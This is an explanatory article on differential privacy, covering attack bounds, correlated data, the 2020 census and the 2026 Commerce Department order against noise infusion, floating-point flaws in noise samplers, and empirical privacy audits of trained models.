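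The program can also calculate the *regret*, which measures how far the μ curve lies from the true one. It is the smallest amount by which both error rates on the true curve must be lowered to put that curve on or below the μ curve. A regret below 0.01 means μ overstates the attacker's greatest advantage by at most two percentage points. For the image classifier, μ is 1.57 and the regret is about 0.001. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues expect a regret below 0.01 for any DP-SGD run with a noise parameter σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps.

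### Re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction

Membership is often not the secret that people care about. An attacker may want to find a description that fits only one person in the data (*singling out*, a first step towards re-identification), to infer an attribute such as HIV status, or to rebuild a record. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove one limit for all three attacks:

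success rate ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

The attacker knows every record except one and has a prior distribution for that record. The baseline is the attacker's highest possible success rate without seeing the output.

The proof treats each attack as a membership test. If the attacker guesses correctly about a fixed record with probability a when the mechanism runs without it, then by the definition of f, the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most 1 − f(a) when the record is included. Without the record, the output cannot depend on it, so the average of a over the possible records is at most the baseline success rate. Because f is convex, the average of 1 − f(a) is at most 1 − f evaluated at the average of a, which gives the limit.

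The maximum true-positive rates for membership inference therefore also limit the success rates of the other attacks, with the baseline in place of the false-positive rate. For μ = 1, an attack can succeed at most 0.33% of the time if its baseline is 0.01%, 39% if it is 10%, and 84% if it is 50%.

Kulynych and colleagues calculate upper bounds on the success of attribute inference attacks against the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A standard calculation from ε and δ gives a bound of more than 99 percentage points on the attack's gain over its baseline. A calculation based on Rényi differential privacy gives 73 points, and one based on the trade-off function gives 52. All three figures are for the baseline most favourable to the attacker. The published data has the same protection in each case, and the bounds differ only because some calculations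 are more precise.

A tighter limit lets a data holder add less noise for the same maximum risk. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the sentiment of sentences. They allowed a reconstruction attack to gain at most 15 percentage points over its baseline. Their limit required about 20% less noise than the Rényi calculation and raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 70%. With only two possible answers, 52% is little better than guessing.

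These figures apply to one unit of privacy and depend on the baseline. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could understate the risk by assuming an unrealistically low baseline. With μ = 1, an assumed baseline of 1% gives a maximum success rate of 9%, but if public information about the person already allows a success rate of 25%, the true maximum is 63%. The worst-case gain over all baselines avoids this problem but, like average accuracy, does not distinguish frequent weak evidence from rare certainty.

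### How to report a guarantee

A single pair of ε and δ is also a poor basis for comparing systems, because developers often choose δ according to the size of the dataset. Gomez and colleagues show that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The first has a μ of 1.26 and the second a μ of 1.31, and a smaller μ means more privacy. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting μ whenever the regret is small.

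Gomez and colleagues argue that people can compare values of μ directly, because μ is a valid guarantee whatever the regret. This is their reply to critics who object that μ and the regret are just another pair of numbers, like ε and δ. An ε can't be interpreted this way until its δ is known.

The best argument for keeping ε and δ is that they apply to every mechanism. Gaussian differential privacy does not cover random publication, because the privacy loss can be infinite and no finite μ is valid. For some other mechanisms, including some that adapt the noise to the actual dataset, researchers have proved only a pure or approximate guarantee and do not know the trade-off function.

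μ can also describe a mechanism badly. Randomised response with ε = ln 3 satisfies Gaussian differential privacy only for μ of at least 1.35. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that μ permits a true-positive rate of 16%, while ε gives the correct limit of 3%. Gomez and colleagues accept these limits. Where μ fits poorly, they recommend publishing the tightest description available, such as a table of the privacy profile, in addition to ε at a fixed δ.

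Another practical advantage of ε is that policymakers already have guidelines for it. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) converts these guidelines to μ by finding the value that gives an attacker the same success. The μ that matches pure ε = 1 falls from 0.4 at a false-positive rate of 1% to 0.23 at 0.001%, because Gaussian noise allows larger probability ratios for rarer events. The paper recommends μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule, and μ = ε/3 where low-probability events do not matter.

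This rule is for setting a new privacy budget, not for converting an existing guarantee. A mechanism with pure ε = 1 does not necessarily satisfy Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 0.2. Without further knowledge of the mechanism, its developer can claim a μ no smaller than about 1.23.

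## What the guarantee does not protect and does not decide

ε and δ limit what an attacker gains from a mechanism's use of one person's data, but not what the attacker can learn about that person from other people's data or from a stolen copy of the file. The definition doesn't set ε, so whoever runs the mechanism chooses it and, with it, how much accuracy to lose.

### Facts about populations and groups

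The first Cancer Prevention Study followed American volunteers until 1972 and linked smoking to cancer. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* points out that a chain smoker born after 1972 may pay more for insurance because of this study, although it cannot have used that person's data. A smoker who did volunteer pays more for the same reason, and would have paid more even without taking part.

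Suppose a study of 10,000 smokers finds that 1,500 develop lung cancer, and the researchers publish the count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. The published rate is 15%, give or take about 0.03 percentage points. One participant's record changes the true rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. An insurer who had estimated the risk at 1% now estimates it at 15% for every smoker, and practically all of that change comes from other people's records.

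The definition deliberately permits inferences about a person that don't depend on their own data, because learning facts about populations is the purpose of statistics. Kifer and colleagues count an unwanted inference as a breach only if the use of the person's own data caused it. They treat every inference caused this way as potentially sensitive, so that people can later change their minds about what to keep secret. Insurance law determines whether insurers may use the permitted inferences to charge smokers more.

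A differentially private release can also reveal facts about small groups. Suppose 300 of the 500 residents of a neighbourhood are not citizens, and a census office publishes that count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. The published number will fall between 290 and 310 more than 99% of the time. An official who assumes that any given resident is a non-citizen will be right 60% of the time, and can send inspectors to the whole neighbourhood. To hide the fact, the office would have to treat 300 residents as one unit of privacy, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise to about 850.

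### Correlated records

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected that protecting a single record may not protect the person it describes when other records are correlated with it.

Suppose Bob lives with nine relatives and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. A clinic publishes the number of infected people in the household with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. The true count is 0 or 10, so an attacker guesses that Bob is infected if the published number is above 5. This guess is wrong only if the noise exceeds 5 in the wrong direction, which happens with probability ½ · e^(−2.5), or 4.1%. An attacker who starts with even odds is therefore right 95.9% of the time. For an attacker who already knows the other nine records, ε = 0.5 would limit the accuracy of a guess about Bob's record to 62%.

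Michael Tschantz, Shayak Sen and Anupam Datta replied to this kind of objection in *SoK: Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2020). They argue that differential privacy limits the effect of changing one person's data while everything else stays the same, and that this limit holds without any assumption about correlations. If the clinic deletes Bob's record before counting, the true count is 0 or 9, and the best attack is still right 94.7% of the time. Including his record raises that by only 1.2 percentage points.

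The change is to Bob's record, not his health. Writing "healthy" in his file leaves his relatives' records as they are, even though the relatives might also have escaped the disease if Bob had never caught it.

This reply is correct about what the definition promises, and the promise helps Bob decide whether to answer the clinic's questions. It helps the clinic less, because the clinic decides for all ten people at once and can foresee that the number will expose them. Here the clinic can choose the household as the unit of privacy. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why that may not work in an epidemic. One contagious person may affect every other record, so only an empty dataset would be free of that person's influence. Noise that hid the difference between the real dataset and an empty one would make the output useless.

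### Pufferfish

Kifer and Machanavajjhala went on to propose Pufferfish, a framework in which the data holder lists the secrets to protect and the probability distributions from which the data might have come. For every listed distribution θ, every listed pair of secrets s and s′, and every output y, the mechanism must satisfy

Pr[M(X) = y | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) = y | s′, θ].

Here X is a random dataset drawn from θ, and the secrets might be "Bob is infected" and "Bob is healthy". The probabilities therefore account for randomness in both the data and the mechanism, whereas differential privacy treats the datasets as fixed. For Bob's household, the mechanism must hide the difference between 0 and 10, so ε = 0.5 requires Laplace noise of scale 20 instead of 2.

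The guarantee depends on which distributions the data holder lists. The protection may fail if the list omits the distribution that describes the real data, but listing every conceivable distribution rules out all useful outputs.

Pufferfish also lacks the composition property that data holders rely on in differential privacy, so two outputs that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. Suppose three people each have a secret bit, and the only distribution on the list treats the bits as independent tosses of a fair coin. One mechanism publishes whether the first two bits are equal. Its output leaves each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the mechanism satisfies Pufferfish with ε = 0. Another mechanism publishes whether the sum of all three bits is odd, and it also has ε = 0. An attacker who sees both outputs can work out the third bit with certainty. Neither mechanism is differentially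 private, because each publishes an exact answer that changing one bit can change.

Bai and colleagues construct mechanisms that leak nothing when run once but have a good chance of revealing the whole database when run twice. They then prove that a Pufferfish mechanism's ε values add up over several runs only if it meets certain conditions, including inequalities of the same kind as those in differential privacy.

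They also prove that a mechanism satisfying pure differential privacy for each entry in a table satisfies Pufferfish with an ε that depends on how strongly the entries influence one another, and that these ε values do add up. In Bob's household all ten records change together, so a mechanism with ε = 0.05 for one record has a Pufferfish ε of 0.5.

A data holder whose data are correlated can therefore keep existing differentially private software and run it at a smaller ε. Bai and colleagues tested this on Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends on the one before. Their answers to questions about the most common states were much more accurate than those of an earlier method, which worked only with Laplace noise. The objection from correlated data is a reason to account for the correlations when choosing ε. It does not provide a replacement for differential privacy, since an alternative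 that composes needs the same kind of inequality.

### Secrets that many records share

The same secret can also appear in several records because people copied it. VaultGemma's guarantee, for example, covers one training sequence at a time. It is very strong for a random card number that appears in a single sequence, but the published ε and δ give no limit for a number that appears in 13 sequences. Diwan and colleagues tested the model on repeated passages, and it reproduced some of them.

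A larger unit of privacy helps only if it contains all the copies of a secret. Suppose 20 users of a forum each post the home address of someone who has no account there, and a developer trains a model on the posts with a user-level guarantee of ε = 2. No single user's data contains all 20 copies, and the guarantee for the 20 users together weakens to ε = 40.

The definition allows a model to learn whatever many people contributed, whether that is a person's address or the name of a capital city. Developers can remove duplicates and filter out personal details before training, but exact matching misses an address that users write in different ways. The value of ε does not measure how well such filtering worked.

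### Leaks outside the published output

The inequality applies to the output M(x), not to the dataset x, which a trusted holder stores. A thief who copies x learns everything in it, whatever the value of ε, and so does a dishonest employee or an agency that obtains the file under a court order. Protecting x from these threats requires encryption, access controls and law.

Randomised response is an exception, because the holder receives only randomised answers. If each answer is true with probability 3/4, about a quarter of the answers in a stolen list are false. The resulting count is much less accurate than one a trusted holder could publish at the same ε.

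The guarantee covers only what the privacy analysis counts as output, and an attacker may be able to observe more than that. Suppose a program normally answers in two seconds but takes ten if a certain patient is in the file. An attacker who can time the program learns whether the patient is in the file, even if the program adds the right amount of noise to its answer. To cover this leak, the analysis would have to treat the running time as part of the output.

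### Exact figures beside noisy ones

Data holders sometimes publish exact statistics from the same records they used for a differentially private release. An exact count has no finite ε, so the composition rules give no finite total ε for the releases together.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011) show how much damage earlier exact releases can do. Suppose a table counts the people in each of 1,000 categories, and an office has published the exact sum of every pair of adjacent cells. These 999 sums are not enough to determine the 1,000 counts. The office then publishes every cell with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. Each person is in only one cell, so the whole noisy table is 0.5-differentially private under the add-or-remove definition of neighboring datasets.

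The noise in each cell has a standard deviation of 2.8, but the exact sums link every cell to the first. If the first two cells add up to 100 and the second contains 60 people, the first must contain 40. Each of the 1,000 noisy counts therefore gives a separate estimate of the first cell, and the average of these estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.09. The attacker rounds the average to the nearest whole number and works out the rest of the table exactly.

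When a holder publishes exact figures, the remaining guarantee covers only pairs of datasets that agree on those figures. In this table, any change to one person's record alters at least one of the sums, so nobody has any protection. Other exact figures do far less harm, such as the state populations from the 2020 US census. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) explains that these were published exactly and determine each state's seats in Congress and votes in the Electoral College. Changing a person's race, age or address within a state does not affect these totals, so the guarantee still covers those facts, but it does not cover which state the person lives in.

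### Choosing ε for the 2020 census

The definition works in the same way for ε = 0.01 and ε = 20, so it does not determine which value to use. A data holder can calculate how each choice affects privacy and accuracy. With Laplace noise, for example, halving the error doubles ε, while with Gaussian noise it quadruples ρ, the mean of the privacy loss. Kifer and colleagues leave it to the agency that collects the data to weigh privacy against usefulness.

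For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau replaced record swapping with a system based on differential privacy. Officials said faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial databases had made it easier to re-identify people, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. The Bureau had also rebuilt records from its own 2010 tables, and federal law forbids it to publish anything that identifies an individual's answers.

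In April 2021 the Bureau released test data with a total ε of 12.2. Many data users had said that the noise would make the statistics unusable, and in June the Bureau settled on a total ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Of this, 17.14 was for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing units. The total is higher than necessary because it adds two values that were converted from ρ separately. Converting the combined ρ of 2.63 at once, with the exact formula for Gaussian noise, gives an ε of about 16.7.

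An ε of 19.61 allows an output to be more than 300 million times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour. That bound alone provides almost no privacy protection, so the argument for the Bureau's choice depends on the rest of the privacy loss distribution. Gaussian noise with ρ = 2.63 limits an attacker with 50–50 prior odds to about 87% accuracy, even if the attacker knows everyone else's answers and uses every noisy table. Kifer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Bureau, add that the guarantee can be calculated separately for each kind of inference. If an attacker wants to know only one fact about a person, much of the privacy budget may have been used on statistics unrelated to that fact.

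Even so, 87% is weak protection compared with textbook examples, but many data users still thought the Bureau had given up too much accuracy. In March 2021, Alabama, supported by 16 other states, sued to stop the use of differential privacy in the redistricting data. A court declined to intervene, and Alabama later dropped the case. States then drew their voting districts using the noisy data.

Some of the errors that users complained about came from later processing, not from the noise itself. Noisy counts can be negative, and the totals for small areas may not add up to those for larger ones, so the Bureau adjusted them. Such adjustments do not weaken the privacy guarantee, but they can introduce bias. Suppose an office adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to the counts for 1,000 empty blocks and replaces every negative result with zero. The blocks now appear to contain an average of one person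 each, or about 1,000 in total. If the county total is fixed, the office has to subtract those people from the counts for inhabited places.

According to the American Redistricting Project, a Columbia University professor sued in October 2022 for the files the Census Bureau had produced after adding noise but before adjusting them, to measure the distortion from the adjustments. Publishing such files need not weaken the guarantee, because the privacy calculation already covers the noisy counts.

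### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, decided the question of accuracy differently. Its order DAO 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), covers all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release to the public. The order makes accurate and objective information "a primary objective" and states, "Any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies."

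Under the order, agencies should prefer *coarsening* to the other remaining methods. Coarsening means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or merging categories. Agencies may use *suppression*, which means withholding values, only as a last resort, where the law forbids coarsening or coarsening would largely defeat the purpose of the statistics.

The order defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values to certain entries, and does not name differential privacy. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) summarises what Census Bureau leaders said at a statistics conference in August about how they interpret the order.

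| Method | Status under the Bureau's reading |
|---|---|
| Rounding, merging categories, reporting ranges | Preferred |
| Withholding values | Last resort |
| Rounding up or down at random, publishing from a random subsample | Allowed |
| Differential privacy and other random changes to values | Barred |
| Swapping records between households | Barred |
| Synthetic data | Barred as a final product, allowed for purposes such as testing code |

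The order allows some randomness, such as random rounding. An agency might publish a count of 413 as 410 with probability 70% and as 420 with probability 30%. Adding one person changes each probability by ten percentage points, so the method satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1. This δ is unacceptably large by the usual standards. Someone who knows that the true count is either 410 or 411 would learn from a published 420 that it is 411.

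### The government's reasons

*Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, an August 2026 Census Bureau article, acknowledges concerns that noise made the Bureau's statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, and calls the order "a positive shift". A Commerce Department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined public confidence, but did not respond when NPR asked for examples.

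At the August conference, Bureau leaders added that noise changes statistics in ways that are hard to explain to users. They described the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality as a policy question, and said that accuracy was now the priority. Jarosz and colleagues, who are critics of the order, say the leaders supported their case with anecdotes but no substantial research.

The definition of differential privacy does not set the balance between privacy and accuracy, so the leaders are right that it is a policy question. An agency that wants more accuracy can choose a larger ε. Several people in the audience objected that the order instead restricts the methods, and they considered the choice of methods a technical matter for the agencies' experts.

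Banning noise does not guarantee smaller errors. Rounding counts to the nearest ten gives a typical error of 2.9, about the same as Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. Rounding is also easy for readers to understand, and its error never exceeds 5, whereas the error from Laplace noise exceeds 5 about 8% of the time. But rounding does not give the same protection. If an attacker knows that the count is either 414 or 415, the rounded figure reveals which is correct, because 414 rounds to 410 and 415 rounds to 420. Ordinary rounding therefore fails the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy for every finite ε and every δ below 1.

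### The reply of Dwork and co-signatories

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), which many other researchers in the field also signed, argued in July 2026 that the order would lead to less useful statistics, weaker confidentiality or both. According to the article, the ban covers much more than differential privacy. The Bureau had swapped records in every census from 1990 to 2010, had used noise in its Quarterly Workforce Indicators since 2002, and had applied differential privacy to commuting data since 2008. By the article's account, coarsening and suppression worked for most national totals but failed for fine geographic or industrial detail.

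An example in the article shows how coarsened figures can still expose a business. Two towns in a county, North Bend and South Bend, each have one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing the number of employees in either industry in either town would expose a single firm, so the agency publishes only sums of two firms. Suppose these are the true numbers:

| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total |
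|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| South Bend | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Published total | 32 | 13 | |

The four totals leave one degree of freedom. If the North Bend brewery had 13 employees, the other firms could have 4, 19 and 9, and every total would stay the same. But the agency might also publish a total of 20 for the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company. The two breweries together have 32 employees, and the two South Bend firms have 28. Adding 32 and 20 and subtracting 28 gives 24, which is twice the number at the North Bend brewery, so that brewery has 12 employees. The other three numbers follow by subtraction, so the five exact totals together reveal the number of employees at every firm, even though each total combines two firms.

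Suppression has the same problem. If an agency withholds one cell from a table with exact totals, anyone can recover it by subtraction, so the agency has to withhold other cells too. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) warns that this can cause cascading gaps across tables.

Dwork also attributes the order to political interest, citing the Center for Renewing America, which was founded by the director of the White House budget office. The center complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to establish individuals' citizenship from the census, but the law already forbids the Bureau to publish such information about individuals. Dwork also says that the department bypassed legally required procedures. This is less clear because, as Jarosz and colleagues note, department orders of this kind do not normally require public notice and comment.

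The Association of Public Data Users (2026) reports in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* that even critics of the 2020 methods worry about losing access to information on their communities. John Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether the department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*.

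### The position in December 2026

The first major effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, the annual source of most local statistics on subjects such as education and occupation. In August the Bureau said it could not yet set a date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was looking for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026) blamed the order for the delay in a letter of 4 September.

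The Census Bureau (2026) released the one-year estimates on 29 October, for areas with at least 65,000 people and in simplified form for areas with at least 20,000. It did not explain in its announcement how it had protected them. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the next five-year estimates in January 2027. The five-year estimates cover much smaller areas, where coarsening and suppression are likely to remove the most detail. The next set combines four years of data protected by the old methods with one year under the new rules. The five-year estimates for 2029 will be the first entirely free of added noise.

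The order does not affect published data from the 2020 census. It also exempts Bureau staff's research papers that carry a disclaimer. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now because agreements with 12 states require it.

The consequences for the 2030 census are less certain. The Bureau had planned it assuming it would add noise, and now intends to release demonstration data for public comment in mid-2027. The last redistricting file without noise or swapping dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, gave no figures for the voting-age population and covered individual blocks only in some areas. According to Jarosz and colleagues, leaked planning documents present the order as a reason to drop questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Hardy (2026), in *Counted*, told a panel at Harvard that in October the White House budget office was also reviewing a citizenship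 question and a proposal to reclassify non-citizens as non-residents. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 count, but by then the Bureau will have spent years designing the census without noise.

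## Testing whether a program keeps its stated guarantee

A privacy proof assumes that the mechanism draws noise from the exact distribution, adds real numbers without rounding and samples records as the analysis specifies. A real program rounds its numbers, and it may also use the wrong sensitivity or form batches differently from the analysis. Any of these can make the true ε or δ far larger than the stated one, even when the published results look as noisy as they should.

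### Floating-point noise

Most programs store real numbers as doubles, which have 53 significant binary digits. The textbook way to draw Laplace noise of scale b is to pick a random number U between 0 and 1, compute b · ln U and choose a sign at random. With doubles, the logarithm maps several values of U to the same result and skips other results, which leaves gaps in the noise.

*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that the gaps fall in different places for neighbouring datasets, so an output can reveal which dataset the holder used. With noise of scale 3 and a true value of either 0 or 1, the double two steps above 1.5 can come only from 1, and the next double can come only from 0. Anyone who reads the last digits of either output can tell which true value produced it.

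These outputs have infinite privacy loss, so δ must be at least the probability of producing one of them. Mironov found that, for scales up to 3, this probability was close to 100% at the smallest scales and never fell below 35%. Even at a scale of one million, where ε should be 10⁻⁶ and δ should be zero, a single answer rules out the neighbouring count almost 40% of the time.

Mironov used the flaw to copy a database of 18,000 records from PINQ, a system for private queries. The attack asks how many records begin with each character. Each answer rules out about 40% of the wrong counts, so repeating a query a few times leaves only the right one, and the attacker moves on to longer prefixes. The full attack took fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total nominal ε below 10⁻⁶. All four general-purpose systems of the time had the flaw. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) extended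 the attack to Gaussian noise, including the noise in privately trained deep learning models.

Mironov's *snapping mechanism* adds the noise, rounds the sum to a multiple of the smallest power of two that is at least the noise scale b, and restricts the result to the range from −B to B. For a count at ε = 0.5 and a B of about a million, this means rounding to an even number. The extra error is at most 1, and ε rises by about one billionth. Rounding only the noise, before adding it, does not solve the problem, because if the noise is always a multiple of 2⁻³² and the true values for two datasets differ by 2⁻³³, the datasets have no possible output in common.

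### Exact discrete noise

The discrete Gaussian distribution of Canonne and colleagues avoids double-precision floating-point numbers. The noise is an integer z with probability proportional to exp(−z²/(2σ²)). It satisfies the same zCDP bound as continuous Gaussian noise, and its variance is no larger.

Their sampler needs only random bits and exact arithmetic on fractions. Its basic tool is a coin that lands heads with probability e^(−γ), where γ is a fraction between 0 and 1. To simulate it, the program tosses coins whose chances of heads are γ, γ/2, γ/3 and so on, and stops at the first tails. The number of tosses is odd with probability

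1 − γ + γ²/2 − γ³/6 + …,

which is the series for e^(−γ). The program never has to compute an exponential.

The program uses these coins to draw discrete Laplace noise Y, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(−|Y|/t) for a whole number t. It keeps Y with probability exp(−(|Y| − σ²/t)²/(2σ²)) and otherwise draws again. Multiplying the two expressions cancels the terms in |Y| and leaves a constant times exp(−Y²/(2σ²)), which is the discrete Gaussian.

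This works directly for counts, but other statistics need rounding before noise is added. Slides by Desfontaines (2023) list OpenDP as fixed and Diffprivlib as still vulnerable, except for its optional snapping mechanism for Laplace noise.

Exact samplers can also leak information through their running time, the other flaw that Jin and colleagues studied. If larger noise values take more coin tosses to generate, someone who times the program can estimate how much noise to subtract.

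### Underestimated sensitivity

If a statistic's true sensitivity is ten times the value in the code, Laplace noise gives ten times the stated ε. The code can understate the sensitivity because of a mathematical error, or because of rounding even when the mathematics is right.

Mironov gives the example of a program that adds 2³⁰ + 1 numbers from left to right. The first is 2³⁰ and all the others are −2⁻²³. The correct total is 2³⁰ − 128, and the program returns it. If the first number is 1 larger, the program returns 2³⁰ + 1, because doubles just above 2³⁰ are 2⁻²² apart, so each subtraction moves the total by only half that gap and rounding undoes it.

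In one contrived dataset, changing one value by 1 changes the computed sum by 129. Laplace noise meant to give ε = 0.5 then gives a true ε of at least 64.5. This violates the guarantee because the definition covers every dataset, and an attacker who can insert records might construct a similar one. Adding whole numbers avoids the rounding error, and so can Kahan summation, which keeps track of what rounding removes.

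### Shuffled batches

The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, but many programs shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers commonly apply the Poisson bound to shuffled training, although it does not formally hold there.

A worst case shows how large the error can be. Suppose a program makes one pass through the data in 1,000 batches, and the noise has a standard deviation of half the gradient limit C. Every record has a gradient of −C except the target, which has +C. Poisson accounting gives an ε of a little over 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

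With shuffling, all batches have the same total before noise except the target's, which is 2 higher, or 1 higher if a null record replaces the target. An attacker can guess "in" whenever some noisy total is more than 4 above the usual level. This gives a true-positive rate of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and a false-positive rate of about 10⁻⁹, which is possible only if ε is at least 10. This lower bound is three times the stated value, and the same as if the attacker had known the target's batch from the start.

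More noise would make the batch harder to find, and real gradients rarely line up like this. Modi and colleagues tested both kinds of batches on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found no consistent difference. One estimation method gave lower bounds on ε of 1.37 for shuffling and 1.07 for Poisson sampling, while another gave 1.34 and 2.71. It is safest to sample as the proof assumes, or to claim no benefit from sampling.

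### How an audit works

An *audit* attacks the running program to find out how much it leaks. It has five steps:

1. Choose two neighbouring datasets. The auditor often plants an artificial record, called a *canary*, such as an image with the wrong label.
2. Run the program many times with the canary and many times without it.
3. Give each output a score, such as the trained model's error on the canary, and choose a threshold for guessing "in".
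4. Measure the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) on fresh runs.
5. Convert the two rates into a lower bound on ε.

The conversion rearranges the limit that differential privacy places on every membership test:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If the TPR is 5%, the FPR is 0.1% and δ is negligible, the lower bound on ε is ln 50, or about 3.9. A program with a stated ε of 2 would fail this audit if the rates were exact.

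However, the auditor only has estimates of the rates. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a conservative confidence interval for each rate, based on the number of trials. The auditor puts the lower end of the TPR interval and the upper end of the FPR interval into the formula. The table shows the result at 95% confidence, with the observed TPR fixed at 5% and the observed FPR at 0.1%.

| Runs with each dataset | True positives | False positives | Lower bound on ε |
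|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 3.7 |

The number of runs also limits the ε that an auditor can demonstrate. With 200 runs on each dataset, an attack that never makes a mistake shows only that ε is at least 4.0. Demonstrating an ε of 10 would take about 80,000 runs on each dataset, again with no mistakes. *UniAud* (2025), a framework for auditing in one training run, mentions other confidence intervals and Bayesian techniques that give tighter bounds.

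Auditors often take two shortcuts. They choose the best threshold on the same runs they use to measure the error rates, which favours thresholds that did well by luck. They also assume that the program's trade-off function is exactly Gaussian, so that one pair of error rates determines the whole curve. Modi and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail when a program samples its data or releases only the last of several results.

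### Audits of trained models

Training thousands of models takes a lot of computation. In 2023 Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski introduced an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and can skip the unclear ones. If the guarantee holds with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If 600 of 1,000 guesses are right, ε is at least 0.30 with 95% confidence.

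Modi and colleagues mostly used the older approach, training 200 models with the canary and 200 without. The attacker saw only the final model and could choose the canary but not its gradient. The table gives their lower bounds for MNIST with a blank image as the canary. The proven guarantee was ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| How they calculated the bound | 400 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian curve assumed, threshold chosen on the same models | 3.71 | 4.01 |
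| No assumed curve, threshold chosen on the same models | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| No assumed curve, threshold chosen on a separate half | 0.18 | 0.89 |

Only the last row is formally valid. The same training run can seem to leak a lot or very little depending on the statistical method, so a reported lower bound means little unless the method is also given. A one-run audit with 500 mislabelled canaries gave a lower bound of 0.20 for a model trained at ε = 10 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

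Measured values for language models can be even lower. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses random strings that already occur in the training text, such as hashes, so the auditor does not need to plant canaries. The estimate for Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter model, averaged 0.086 over four runs at a stated ε of 5.

The choice of canary also matters. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on Enron emails. They planted 3,000 canaries and held back another 3,000 from the same source for comparison. They scored each canary by how much the log-probability of its text increased during fine-tuning.

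Their best canaries for membership inference were texts that Gemma had written at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. These texts are unusual enough to stand out but regular enough for the model to learn. The main experiments used ordinary fine-tuning without differential privacy. In further tests with private training, the new canaries revealed leakage that an auditor using only the older kinds would have missed, since every older kind gave an estimated μ below 1.35 in those cases.

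### Why measured bounds fall below proven ones

In these audits, the measured ε was 2.5 to almost 60 times smaller than the proven one. Part of the gap is statistical. With 400 models and no assumed curve, the MNIST audit could not have shown an ε above 4, even with a perfect attack.

The auditor's attacker is also weaker than the one in the proof, who sees the model after every step and can give the target any gradient within the limit. Most real attackers see only the finished model. An ordinary dataset and canary may be far from the worst case the proof must cover.

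Most of the evidence is against a third possible explanation, that the accounting for DP-SGD is too pessimistic. Modi and colleagues cite audits that came within about 30% of the proven ε, first with attackers who set the gradients and later with some who saw only the final model. The attacks by Pradhan and colleagues also came close to the proven value. The accounting is therefore nearly exact for the attackers it assumes, though it may still overstate the risk to a typical record.

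### Why passing an audit proves little

An auditor who finds a lower bound on ε that exceeds the stated value has refuted the guarantee, at the audit's level of confidence. One attack on one pair of neighbouring datasets is enough, provided the audit uses the same neighbour relation and the same δ as the guarantee. A bound at or below the stated ε shows only that this attack found no violation on this pair, whereas the definition covers all pairs and all sets of outputs.

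Rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose a program publishes its whole dataset once in 10,000 runs on average, although its stated δ is 10⁻⁵. An auditor who runs it 400 times has a 96% chance of never seeing this happen. The floating-point flaw Mironov found affects a large share of outputs, but the evidence is in the last digits. An auditor who only checks whether the published number is above some threshold would miss it too.

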